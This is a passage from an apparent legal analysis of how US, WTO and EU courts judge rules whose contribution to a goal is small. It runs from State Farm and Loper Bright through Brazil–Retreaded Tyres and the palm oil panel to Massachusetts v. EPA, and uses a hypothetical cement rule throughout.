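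The court deferred here to a prediction that almost nothing would go wrong, whereas in Ethyl the court had deferred to a prediction of danger. An agency that estimates that its own climate rule will have a small effect can therefore expect judges to accept the estimate if it used a respectable method. Whether 0.008 °C is too little to bother with is a separate question that cannot be determined with a climate model.

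### Reasons for repealing a rule

The US Supreme Court case *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the repeal of a car safety rule, which rested on something close to a futility argument. In 1977 the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But manufacturers decided to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981, after a change of president, the highway safety agency cancelled the requirement. It said many drivers would detach the belts, so it could no longer be confident that the rule would make people significantly safer.

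The Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency had not justified the repeal. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency had not discussed. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. Unlike an ordinary belt, an automatic belt works unless the driver takes the trouble to detach it, so many drivers might leave it in place out of laziness. Justice White wrote that an agency may regulate or deregulate under uncertainty, but cannot justify its decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

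The decision prevents an agency from treating a repeal as if it had never regulated. The agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the choice. In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Court clarified that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must give more detailed reasons if the new policy depends on facts that contradict its earlier findings.

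If an agency repeals the cement rule because it achieves too little, the natural objection after State Farm is that the agency should have considered a stricter rule. That objection is strong if a stricter rule would achieve much more, but weaker if even closing every kiln would avoid only a tiny amount of warming. The agency would then have to explain why it used to think that amount was worth avoiding.

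### Agencies that proceed in steps

In National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC (1984), the D.C. Circuit allowed agencies to regulate in steps, much as Oklahoma's legislators could regulate opticians and leave the sellers of ready-made glasses for later. The Federal Communications Commission had authorised satellite television broadcasts directly to homes under light, interim rules. It put off some decisions until it could see how the new service developed. Existing broadcasters argued that it should have settled more of these questions first.

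The court mostly sided with the commission. It quoted the Supreme Court's line about reform one step at a time and said that an agency facing a novel development need not deal with all of it at once, though it noted that agencies deserve less deference than Congress on this point. The commission lost only on its exemption of some satellite services from the statutory rules on broadcasting, which the court held the statute did not allow. So an agency can act in stages, but it can't use that approach to suspend a duty that Congress imposed.

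The same court applied this limit in the 2013 case about carbon dioxide from sources such as ethanol. It struck down the EPA's exemption for these emissions because the agency had not said what it thought the Clean Air Act ultimately required, so the judges could not tell what the exemption was a first step toward.

These cases help an agency that regulates cars this year and power stations later. It is less clear how they apply to a global problem, where other governments must take most of the later steps. The agency can at least argue that it is doing the part Congress assigned to it.

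### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, courts also generally deferred to agencies when a statute was unclear. Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1984) concerned the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified sources of pollution in areas with dirty air but didn't say whether a "source" was a whole factory or each piece of equipment inside it. The EPA under Ronald Reagan chose the whole factory, which let a company install a dirty boiler without such a permit if it made offsetting cuts elsewhere on the site. The previous administration had favoured the stricter reading.

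The Supreme Court upheld the change under a two-part test. If Congress had clearly settled the matter, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have chosen another. Chevron began as a victory for deregulation, though environmentalists later relied on it heavily. It also meant that courts could uphold opposite readings of the same words by two administrations.

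The Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024). Herring fishermen had objected to a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute let the government require observers but did not clearly require boats like theirs to pay for them. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must use their independent judgment to decide what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it since, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

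Courts still defer to agencies in two ways. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to be lenient when reviewing an agency's findings of fact and policy choices. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency used it reasonably. If Congress creates an AI regulator, the regulator's discretion will depend heavily on the wording of such clauses.

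The agency might say that its cement rule is futile because it would avoid only 0.008 °C of warming. A court should largely defer to that estimate but decide for itself whether the statute requires a rule to have a material effect on global temperatures. If the statute leaves that choice to the agency, the court should ask whether the agency had sensible reasons for it. The EPA now relies on Loper Bright for its own reading of the Clean Air Act, but that decision only makes judges responsible for interpreting the statute and doesn't favour a narrow reading over a broad one.

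Ethyl probably survives this change because Wright called the EPA's interpretation correct, though he also said he owed it considerable deference. The requirement that a contribution be "significant" is less certain to survive, since Wright took that word from the EPA. A court today would have to decide independently how large a contribution the statute requires.

### Costs, and effects beyond one project

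An agency may have to consider whether a small benefit is worth its cost. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power stations if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that it was, without considering cost. It later estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the measurable benefits of reducing the toxic pollutants themselves would be only $4 million to $6 million. In Michigan v. EPA (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that ignoring cost was unreasonable, because deciding whether a regulation is "appropriate" naturally includes considering its cost.

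Michigan v. EPA (2015) did not hold that the small direct benefit of the EPA's mercury rule for power plants made the rule unlawful. The EPA had also estimated benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion, mostly because the same equipment would remove other pollutants, and the Court did not decide whether the agency could count these. Nor did it require the agency to put a dollar value on every advantage and disadvantage. The EPA again found regulation appropriate in 2016, reversed that finding in 2020 and restored it in 2023.

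Courts have reached a different answer under other statutes. In American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust although the agency had not weighed their costs against their benefits. The Court concluded that Congress had already done that weighing when it told OSHA to protect workers as far as "feasible". So the cost of the cement rule matters in court if the statute makes it relevant. Even then, Michigan doesn't settle whether the agency may count climate benefits to people abroad, who receive most of them.

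Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) concerned the approval of a project rather than a limit on pollution. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act required the board to study the environmental effects first, and its report ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court still wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage elsewhere.

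The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about how far to trace a project's effects and in how much detail. The board did not have to study separate projects that it didn't regulate. He added that the statute requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't require any particular response to them. The case offers limited help to an agency that wants to repeal a pollution rule, because deciding how much to write about distant emissions is different from deciding that emissions from the sources an agency does regulate are too small to matter.

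Several of the doctrines can apply to the same rule:

| Doctrine | Question it governs | Who decides | Which agency it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethyl (1976) | Can the agency act before harm is proved, and count exposure from other sources? | The court reads the statute; the agency weighs the evidence | Mainly one that regulates, but the need for a "significant" contribution can help one that repeals |
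| Benzene (1980) | Is the risk large enough to regulate under this statute? | The agency, which must support its finding with evidence | Mainly one that repeals or declines to act |
| Baltimore Gas (1983) | Is a scientific prediction reasonable? | The agency, with light review | Both |
| State Farm (1983) | Did the agency explain its decision properly? | The court | Neither in particular; it protects existing rules from hasty repeal |
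| National Association of Broadcasters (1984) | Can the agency leave part of a problem for later? | The agency, within the limits of the statute | Mainly one that regulates gradually |
| Chevron (1984 to 2024) | What does an ambiguous statute mean? | The agency, if its reading was reasonable | Both, until 2024 |
| Loper Bright (2024) | What does the statute mean, and how much discretion does it give? | The court; the agency then uses any discretion it has | Either, depending on which has the better reading |
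| Michigan (2015) | Must the agency consider cost before regulating? | The court decides whether cost counts; the agency weighs it | Mainly one that repeals, unless the benefits are large |
| Seven County (2025) | How far must an environmental study trace a project's effects? | The agency, with substantial deference | Both, but only for the study itself |

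## Contribution tests in trade law and EU law, 1990 to 2025

If a country applies its cement limits to imports as well, other governments can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes among its members. If the country belongs to the European Union, companies could also challenge the limits under EU law. Judges in both systems ask how a measure contributes to its aim, a question American judges rarely ask about ordinary economic legislation.

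### The exceptions in Article XX

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids most import bans and quotas. It also forbids a member to treat imports worse than similar domestic products, or one member's products worse than another's. Article XX lists exceptions. Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) covers measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources", if the country also restricts production or consumption at home. A measure that fits one of these exceptions must then satisfy the article's opening words, known as the chapeau, which rule out disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

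The Appellate Body, the WTO's tribunal for appeals, first interpreted these words in US–Gasoline (1996). The EPA wanted to stop petrol from becoming dirtier than it had been in 1990. Most American refiners could use their own 1990 figures as a baseline, but foreign refiners generally had to meet a fixed average, which was harder for those whose petrol had been dirtier than average. Venezuela and Brazil complained. The Appellate Body held that the baselines fell within paragraph (g) and that the United States did not have to prove their actual effect on the air, because causation is difficult to establish and conservation measures may take years to produce visible results. It added that a measure that could not realistically help conservation in any situation very probably had some other purpose.

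The United States still lost the case under the chapeau. It had spared its own refiners the cost of meeting the fixed average without considering the cost to foreign refiners, and it had made too little effort to work with Venezuela and Brazil on checking foreign records.

In US–Shrimp (1998), the resource being protected, sea turtles, lay partly outside the regulating country. Shrimp nets drown turtles, so the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not make their trawlers use a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The Appellate Body declined to say whether a country may protect resources wholly beyond its borders. It held that the migratory, endangered turtles had a "sufficient nexus" with the United States, and it did not ask how many of them the ban would save.

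This ban also failed under the chapeau. The United States had excluded even shrimp caught with the approved device if the exporting country had no American-style programme, although this did not help protect turtles. It had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the Asian complainants. The United States then agreed to accept foreign programmes of comparable effectiveness and kept trying to negotiate, and the revised ban survived a second challenge in 2001.

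### Brazil's waste tyres

The leading case on how much a measure must contribute to its goal is Brazil–Retreaded Tyres (2007). Retreaded tyres are used tyres with a new tread, and they do not last as long as new ones. Brazil banned their import because disease-spreading mosquitoes breed in discarded tyres and piles of them catch fire. The European Communities, as the EU was then called in the WTO, argued that Brazil could not justify the ban without showing how many waste tyres it prevented.

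The panel, which hears a dispute before any appeal, had reasoned that without the imports, Brazilian drivers would buy either new tyres or tyres retreaded in Brazil. New tyres last longer, so drivers throw away fewer of them. Brazilian retreaders reuse tyres that would otherwise already be waste. If drivers buy 100 of these instead of 100 imported retreads, Brazil eventually has 100 fewer tyres to dispose of. Less waste would mean less disease and fewer fires. The panel checked these assumptions against the evidence, for instance confirming that Brazilian factories had the capacity to retread domestic tyres, but it never estimated the total reduction.

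The WTO Appellate Body accepted this method, though it said estimates would have been very useful. It held that a measure contributes to an objective if there is "a genuine relationship of ends and means" between them. It added that a total import ban restricts trade so severely that a panel would find it hard to consider the ban necessary unless it is "apt to make a material contribution". The Appellate Body rejected Brazil's argument that even a marginal contribution would be enough because Brazil wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible.

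The Appellate Body gave climate policy as an example of a field in which results "can only be evaluated with the benefit of time". A small country that wants to ban high-emission cement can therefore defend an import ban with projections, or with reasoning from assumptions that it has tested and supported with evidence. The estimate that a cement rule will avoid 0.008 °C of warming is evidence of this kind. The country does not have to measure the difference in temperature first, although a panel could still ask whether the projected amount is material.

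The Appellate Body also recognised that some problems need many measures at once, and that their separate effects are hard to isolate. Brazil had also banned imports of used tyres, so its retreaders in principle had to use domestic ones. Brazil also required manufacturers and importers of new tyres to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. The Appellate Body considered the ban on retreads a key element of this strategy and assessed its contribution in that context. The European Communities suggested better collection and disposal as alternatives to the ban. The Appellate Body replied that better collection was already part of the strategy and could not replace the ban. It found that landfilling, stockpiling and burning had risks of their own or could deal with only a limited number of tyres.

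Brazil adopted all the measures in this strategy itself, and the tyres piled up in Brazil. But foreign governments adopt most of the other measures that a country's climate law depends on. A panel could extend the reasoning to laws that many countries adopt under a common treaty, but the Appellate Body did not do so.

Brazil lost the case because it exempted some tyres from Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, from its import ban. A Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban after Uruguay complained, so Brazil let in remoulded tyres, a type of retread, from member countries. The panel excused this because the quantities were small. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the reason for discriminating had no connection with health and even worked against the ban's aim, "to however small a degree". It noted that Brazil could have defended the ban on health grounds before the Mercosur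 tribunal but chose not to.

A government that bans imports has to show that the ban does a material amount of good. Its opponents can challenge an exemption from the ban without showing that the exemption does material harm. The amount of harm can be relevant to whether the exemption is justified, but it isn't decisive. For example, a country that exempts a favoured trading partner from its cement limits cannot count on being excused because the partner sells it very little cement.

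### Seals, palm oil and emissions abroad

After the Brazilian case, it was unclear whether every measure had to make a material contribution. The EU banned most seal products in 2009 because many Europeans considered seal hunts cruel. According to a WTO summary, the ban had exceptions for products from hunts by Inuit or other indigenous communities and from hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway argued that the ban had to meet the materiality standard. In EC–Seal Products (2014), the Appellate Body ruled that there is no fixed minimum contribution. A panel weighs the contribution together with the importance of the aim, the restriction on trade and the possible alternatives. The EU had shown that its ban was necessary to protect public morals, but it lost under the chapeau, partly because it had done too little to help Canadian Inuit use the indigenous exception, which mainly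 benefited Greenland.

Malaysia's complaint about palm oil was much closer to the climate problem. EU law set a target for renewable sources to supply 14% of transport energy by 2030, and biofuels could count towards it. But when farmers sell existing crops for fuel, somebody else may clear forest or drain peatland to replace the food, which releases carbon. This form of displacement is called indirect land-use change. The EU therefore capped the contribution of fuels from food and feed crops at 7%, and decided to phase out support by 2030 for those with a high risk of causing indirect land-use change. Only palm oil fell into that category. A WTO panel found in *Certain Measures Concerning Palm Oil and Oil Palm Crop-Based Biofuels* (2024), with one member dissenting, that the phase-out was necessary to protect life and health.

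The EU itself argued that its limits hardly restricted trade because they would affect only "a drop in the ocean" of world palm oil production and consumption. Malaysia replied that this was a surprising claim to make about measures meant to reduce emissions. The panel saw no contradiction that mattered, because a measure often addresses only one part of a larger risk. It wrote that, on a global issue such as climate change, the assessment of one member's measure "cannot be directed at the global impact of the measure in quantitative terms".

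Instead, the panel asked whether the EU's limits were apt to make a material contribution to a much narrower aim, limiting emissions from land-use change associated with crop-based biofuels. It held that they were, since they would by design reduce European demand for these fuels, although both sides seemed to agree that nobody could quantify the contribution. As with the state that bans petrol advertisements, much depends on how the government describes its aim. For a ban on high-emission cement, this panel would presumably have looked at emissions from the cement the country uses, rather than global warming.

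Malaysia's better argument was about displacement. If Europeans burned rapeseed oil instead of palm oil, food producers would need other oils, and because oil palms yield so much per hectare, growing other crops in their place could require more land. Again to play down the effect on trade, the EU had also suggested that Malaysia might have made up its lost sales in India and China. If so, the limits would have changed where people used the palm oil but not how much they used. The WTO panel dealt with substitution in its analysis of discrimination and concluded that it did not undermine the finding of a contribution. But that finding rests on a fall in European demand, which need not reduce world demand by the same amount.

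Most of the emissions would occur outside the EU. The panel found no territorial limit in the text of Article XX and, following US–Shrimp, looked for a sufficient nexus with the EU. It found one because climate change is "inherently global in nature". It also reasoned that the EU was regulating its own demand for fuel, and that some of the emissions might well occur in Europe. The global mixing of greenhouse gases, which opponents of climate rules cite as the reason one country's rule is futile, here gave the EU a legal interest in what happens to forests in Asia.

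The EU still lost part of the case because of how it had administered the phase-out. It had not reviewed in time the data it used to decide which crops were high-risk. It also promised that palm oil producers could have their fuel certified as low-risk, but did not publish the detailed rules until 2022, three years after introducing the phase-out. The dissenting panelist objected to the phase-out itself, seeing an element of protectionism and no good reason to treat palm oil differently from soybeans. According to an expert opinion that Malaysia submitted, soybeans had expanded over about 3.5 times more land than palm oil, although palm oil had grown faster in relative terms.

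Indonesia brought a similar case. The panel found largely for the EU but again criticised how it had prepared, published and administered the measures, according to AFP's *WTO favours EU over Indonesia on palm oil restrictions* (2025). The Appellate Body has not reviewed the reasoning in either case. It currently cannot function, so an appeal effectively blocks a case, as the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) noted about another dispute in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2025* (2025).

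Trade panels sometimes reject a measure because it contributes too little. In China–Raw Materials (2011), China defended its export limits on several minerals and metals partly as a way to reduce pollution from producing them. The panel was not persuaded that the limits made a material contribution to that aim. Restricting exports tends to make a material cheaper at home, which encourages local manufacturers to use more of it, so production may hardly fall.

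### When EU legislation is manifestly inappropriate

EU judges test laws for proportionality. A measure must be suitable for achieving a legitimate aim and no more burdensome than necessary, and its disadvantages must not be excessive for that aim. The test applies to EU legislation and to national laws that restrict free movement between member states, but judges are usually much more lenient with EU legislation.

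The lenient version comes from Fedesa (1990). The EU had banned farmers from using certain hormones to fatten livestock. Drug companies argued that the ban would not work, because inspectors could not detect natural hormones that all meat contains, and farmers would turn to a dangerous black market. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that it would strike down such a law only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The ban met this test because inspectors could use controls other than tests on animals and meat, and it was not obvious that allowing natural hormones would stop a black market in cheaper, more dangerous ones. A cement company that relies on displacement would likewise have to show that displacement makes the law plainly unsuitable, and evidence that some production will move abroad would probably not be enough.

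In Vodafone (2010), mobile operators challenged EU limits on the price of calls that customers made while abroad in the EU. The average price had been €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service. The operators argued that the EU should have capped only the wholesale prices they charged each other. The Court upheld the retail caps too, because operators might not have passed lower wholesale prices on to customers. It said judges do not ask whether a law was the only or the best choice. But the legislature must base its choice on objective criteria, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had studied the options in detail.

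The Commission had done less preparation for the law challenged in Czech Republic v Parliament and Council (2019). After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, it proposed a ban on civilian ownership of some semi-automatic firearms without a formal impact assessment. The Czech government objected that the EU lacked the evidence to judge whether restricting legally owned guns would make people safer. The Court upheld the ban because the legislature had enough information from other studies and consultations. It also accepted an exception that allowed Switzerland, which takes part in the EU's firearms rules, to let former conscripts keep their army rifles. The exception fit the law's aim because Switzerland had long experience of tracking these weapons and their owners.

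A law can fail even this lenient test. In Spain v Council (2006), the Court annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the EU could not show that it had considered the basic facts. The EU had left some labour costs out of its calculations and had not examined the effect on the factories that process raw cotton. A company challenging an EU climate law or the EU AI Act would do better to look for a mistake like this than to argue that the law will have little effect on the world.

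### Starting with steel, and Austria's dentists

In Arcelor (2008), the Court of Justice had to decide whether a climate law could begin with only some polluters. The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, required power stations, steelworks and some other plants to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. It left out the chemical industry and makers of non-ferrous metals such as aluminium. Arcelor, a steelmaker, complained that its competitors could emit for free.

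The Court agreed that the steel, chemical and non-ferrous metal industries were in a comparable position, because any greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to climate change. The EU therefore had to justify treating them differently, whereas an American legislature could have left the challenger to disprove every conceivable reason. But the Court accepted that the EU could introduce a new and complex system step by step, provided it chose the first sectors by objective criteria and reviewed the choice at reasonable intervals. Including the chemical industry, which had about 34,000 installations, would have made the system much harder to run at the start. Non-ferrous metal producers had directly emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 174.8 million from steel.

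A small share thus helped to justify leaving an industry out temporarily. The Court did not suggest that a small emitter has a right to be left out. The EU brought aluminium and much of the chemical industry into the system from 2013.

National governments have less freedom when they restrict trade or businesses from other member states. Austria required anyone who wanted to open a dental clinic to show that the area needed one. It defended this rule as a way to plan health care and control its cost. Authorities in Vienna and Upper Austria refused permits to Hartlauer, a German company, because they thought there were already enough dentists. But dentists could open a group practice without such a permit, even though group practices usually offered the same treatments and could have the same effect on the health system.

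The Court ruled against Austria in Hartlauer (2009), holding that a national law is suitable for its aim only if it "genuinely reflects a concern to attain it in a consistent and systematic manner". Oklahoma's opticians would have had a much better chance under this test. So would a foreign cement producer challenging a member state's exemption for the dirtiest domestic kiln, because saving local jobs would not explain how the exemption fits a law against emissions.

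The consistency requirement concerns exemptions that a government chooses to make, so a member state can meet it even if other countries keep emitting. In Ålands Vindkraft (2014), Sweden had refused to include a wind farm in Finland's Åland Islands in its support scheme for renewable power, although the farm was connected to the Swedish grid. The Court found that this restricted trade but accepted the restriction, partly because renewable energy helps reduce greenhouse gas emissions. It did not ask Sweden to show that its scheme would change the climate by any particular amount.

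### The precautionary principle

EU institutions may also act before scientists have settled whether a danger exists. In 1998 the EU stopped farmers from giving animals virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make them grow faster. The concern was that bacteria in the animals might become resistant, and that if the resistance spread to bacteria in people, related medicines could stop working. In Pfizer (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban, even though the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health. The court relied on the precautionary principle, which the EU treaties make a basis of environmental policy and the courts also apply to public health. Under that principle, the institutions did not have to wait until the reality and seriousness of the risk were fully apparent.

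The court required that the risk not be purely hypothetical and that the institutions first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The institutions may depart from their experts' opinion only for reasons at least as scientifically sound as that opinion.

WTO law has no general precautionary principle of this kind, but the panel in the Malaysian case handled uncertainty in a similar way. The IPCC had expressed "low confidence" in attributing emissions from indirect land-use change to bioenergy. The panel interpreted this as doubt about which emissions came from which crop, and still found a probable risk based on known facts.

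The precautionary principle is less useful against the cement company, which accepts climate science and disputes only whether the rule would help. A government must still show that a precautionary measure is suitable for its aim, although the court in Pfizer also applied the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard to that question. The principle matters more when people disagree about the danger itself, as they do with frontier AI.

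## Massachusetts v. EPA and its consequences, 2007 to 2025

Unlike most of the trade and EU cases, in which governments defended rules they had made, the leading American climate case arose from an agency's refusal to make one. On 20 October 1999, the International Center for Technology Assessment and 18 other private organisations asked the EPA to limit four greenhouse gases from new vehicles: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons. They pointed out that some cars on sale already did much better than the federal fuel-economy standard of 27.5 miles per gallon, and argued that the Clean Air Act required the agency to set limits.

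The EPA received almost 50,000 public comments, most of them short emails in support. Several opponents objected that climate change has causes and effects all over the world, so regulating only American vehicles would be "neither effective nor fair".

In September 2003 the EPA refused the petition. It concluded that the Clean Air Act did not let it issue binding rules on global climate change, and that such rules would be unwise even if it did. It did not think scientists had unequivocally established the link between emissions and warming. It called vehicle standards a "piecemeal approach" and preferred President Bush's programme of research and voluntary cuts. It also worried that American rules would make it harder for the president to persuade developing countries to limit their own emissions. Growth in those countries could quickly outweigh any American reduction, and if they responded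 to American cuts by emitting more, the benefit could disappear.

Twelve states and several local governments joined the environmental groups in challenging the refusal. They lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2005, where each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007).

### The words of section 202(a)(1)

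Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act provides that the head of the EPA "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for the emission of "any air pollutant" from new motor vehicles. The duty applies if the agency's head judges that these emissions "cause, or contribute to" air pollution that can reasonably be expected to put public health or welfare in danger.

"Air pollution" here means the total in the atmosphere, whatever its source, and that total must be dangerous. The vehicles only have to "cause, or contribute to" it. Congress left out the word "significantly", which it used in some other parts of the Act, including the one on factories and power stations. A source that supplies a modest share of a dangerous total can therefore qualify.

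The 1970 Clean Air Act covered pollution that "endangers" health or welfare. In 1977 Congress changed this to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", to endorse Judge Wright's opinion about leaded petrol. The EPA can therefore act on a reasonable forecast before anyone is harmed. "Welfare" includes effects on weather and climate.

The word "shall" requires the agency to set standards once it has made these findings. Cost matters only when the agency sets those standards, because the next paragraph of the Act requires it to allow time for the necessary technology and to consider the cost of using it. The section sets no minimum for how much of the danger the standards must remove, and opponents of climate rules have repeatedly asked courts to supply one.

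### Whether Massachusetts could sue

Before interpreting these words, the Supreme Court had to decide whether anyone was entitled to bring the case. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to genuine disputes, and judges have developed this limit into the doctrine of standing. A claimant must have suffered or be about to suffer a concrete injury, the injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favourable ruling must be likely to redress it. The EPA argued that its refusal to regulate contributed too little to the claimants' injuries to meet the second requirement. It said they also failed the third, because rising emissions in China and India would probably offset any American cut.

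Justice Stevens, who had written the main opinion in the Benzene case, wrote for the majority. He found that Massachusetts had suffered an injury on its coast. According to affidavits that the EPA had not contested, global warming raised sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres in the 20th century, and the state owned a substantial part of the coastal property that further rises threatened.

On causation, Stevens replied that if small steps could never be challenged in court, most regulatory decisions would escape review, because agencies usually deal with very large problems in stages. He quoted the line about reform "one step at a time" from the Oklahoma opticians' case, where it had protected legislators. In Massachusetts, it supported challengers who complained that an agency had not taken even a first step.

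Stevens added that the step was not small. The American transportation sector emitted more than 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1999, over 6% of the world total. On its own, the sector would have ranked as the world's third-largest emitter, behind the European Union and China. He concluded that American vehicles made a "meaningful contribution" by any standard. His figure was for transportation as a whole, however, and he did not name a minimum share.

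The U.S. Supreme Court also held that partial relief is enough. Vehicle standards might not reverse global warming, but they could slow or reduce it. This held despite growth in China and India, because a cut in American emissions would "slow the pace of global emissions increases, no matter what happens elsewhere". The reasoning matches the proportional model of carbon dioxide, in which any cut in emissions reduces warming. Justice Stevens also noted that the EPA was promoting voluntary reductions, which would make little sense if reductions had no effect.

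Two features of the case made standing easier to establish. First, the Clean Air Act gave the claimants a right to challenge the refusal of their petition, so they only had to show some possibility that a ruling would lead the agency to reconsider. Second, Massachusetts was a state. When it joined the Union, it gave up its power to negotiate with China or to force its neighbours to cut emissions, and Stevens held that it was owed "special solicitude" in return. He did not explain how much either feature mattered, so later courts could read the decision broadly or narrowly.

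### The dissent on causation and redress

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, calculated the share differently. He attributed about 6% of global carbon dioxide emissions to domestic motor vehicles, but only 4% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Section 202(a)(1) covers only new vehicles, so the standards might affect just "a fraction of 4 percent". About 80% of greenhouse gas emissions came from outside the United States, and he expected growth there to overwhelm any American reduction many times over. A former head of the EPA's vehicle programme had predicted that other countries would gradually adopt technology developed for American rules, but Roberts considered such predictions fanciful.

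Roberts's main objection was that the injury and the remedy did not match. Massachusetts claimed to be losing land, so he argued that it had to show the standards would probably save land. The majority had shown only that they would reduce emissions. Roberts summarised its view as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit." He also doubted the forecast of lost land. The forecast relied on a computer model of coastal elevations with an average error of about 30 centimetres, while the predicted rise in sea level by 2100 was 20 to 70 centimetres.

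The argument about growth in emissions abroad is weak unless the American cut itself causes some of that growth. The mismatch between injury and remedy is a better objection. A slightly lower sea saves a thin strip of sand on a gently sloping beach, but a coastal road either floods in a storm or stays dry, and the standards would almost certainly make no difference to whether any particular road floods.

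The majority treated a lower risk as a form of relief. Stevens cited an appeals court ruling that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the change in its probability needs to be to establish standing. Roberts would have required the standards to be likely to save specific land. Under his test, hardly anyone could sue over a risk that many countries contribute to, because one country's action rarely determines whether a particular property is lost.

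### Reasons the EPA could not use

The majority had "little trouble" finding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, since the Act's definition covers any substance that enters the outdoor air. The EPA could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. Its concerns about piecemeal regulation and negotiations with developing countries had nothing to do with whether the gases contribute to climate change. Uncertainty would justify not deciding only if it was so profound that the agency could not form a judgment.

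The Supreme Court required the EPA to base its decision on the statute but did not order it to regulate. The Court left open whether the agency could consider policy concerns after finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. On the majority's reading, the EPA could not lawfully refuse to decide whether vehicles contribute to a danger on the ground that other countries might cancel out the benefit of regulating. Justice Scalia, in one of two dissents, would have let the agency postpone its judgment for the reasons it gave.

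### The 2009 finding and the 2010 standards

In December 2009, after a change of president, the EPA concluded in its "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger public health and welfare, and that emissions from new motor vehicles contribute to those gases. American cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, and just over 23% of American emissions in 2007. By the agency's comparison, only China, the United States as a whole, Russia and India emitted more than these vehicles did.

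The EPA (2009) read "contribute" as requiring less than being the only or main cause. It accepted that a "truly trivial or de minimis" share might not count, but gave no percentage. It reasoned that Congress wanted the agency to be able to deal with pollution from many groups of sources, even when no single group causes most of it.

Opponents argued that the agency also had to show that vehicle standards would prevent a substantial part of the danger. They said it could not, because the standards would apply only to new vehicles, would largely duplicate federal fuel-economy rules and would not by themselves reduce global temperatures. Some of the benefit might also be lost if people kept their old cars longer or drove efficient new ones more.

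The EPA replied that the Clean Air Act contains no such requirement. It said Congress had set separate criteria for two decisions, first whether the pollution is dangerous and the vehicles contribute to it, and then how to regulate the vehicles. How well the standards would work was relevant only to the second decision. The agency also relied on Judge Wright's footnote in the leaded petrol case, which separates the two questions in the same way, although opponents were quoting the footnote against the agency.

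The EPA also considered the proposed test unworkable, because before finding a danger it would have to predict the combined effect of several future rules over a decade or more, perhaps taking account of action in other countries. This argument is less convincing than the one from the statutory text, because agencies often make long and uncertain forecasts, and the EPA was about to publish one for its vehicle standards. The agency took a different view in February 2026, when it rescinded the finding.

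According to the EPA's *Climate Change* web page, the agency completed its first greenhouse gas standards in May 2010, for cars and light trucks of model years 2012 to 2016. It expected them to avoid about 960 million tonnes of emissions over the vehicles' lifetimes. It also projected that in 2100 the world would be 0.006 to 0.015 °C cooler, and sea level about a millimetre lower, than without them.

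The tonnes and the temperatures are not directly comparable, because the temperature projection assumes that vehicles sold in later years also meet the standards. By the IPCC's estimate, 960 million tonnes of carbon dioxide cause only about 0.0004 °C of warming. The projected effect is much larger, but it is still close to the 0.008 °C that the imaginary cement law would avoid. Massachusetts had sued over the loss of its coast, and the first rule that followed its victory, three years later, would reduce sea-level rise by roughly a millimetre by the end of the century.

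### No set level of mitigation

Industry groups and several states challenged the finding and the standards in Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA (2012). A unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenges. Two of the panel's judges, Sentelle and Tatel, had disagreed about standing when the court heard the Massachusetts case in 2005.

The challengers again argued that the EPA had to show its standards would meaningfully reduce the danger. They stressed that the Department of Transportation's fuel-economy rules would achieve much of the same reduction anyway. The judges held that the EPA had to set standards once it had made its finding, and that section 202(a)(1) does not make this duty depend on any particular level of mitigation. They added that the standards would achieve meaningful mitigation, citing the reduction of 960 million tonnes.

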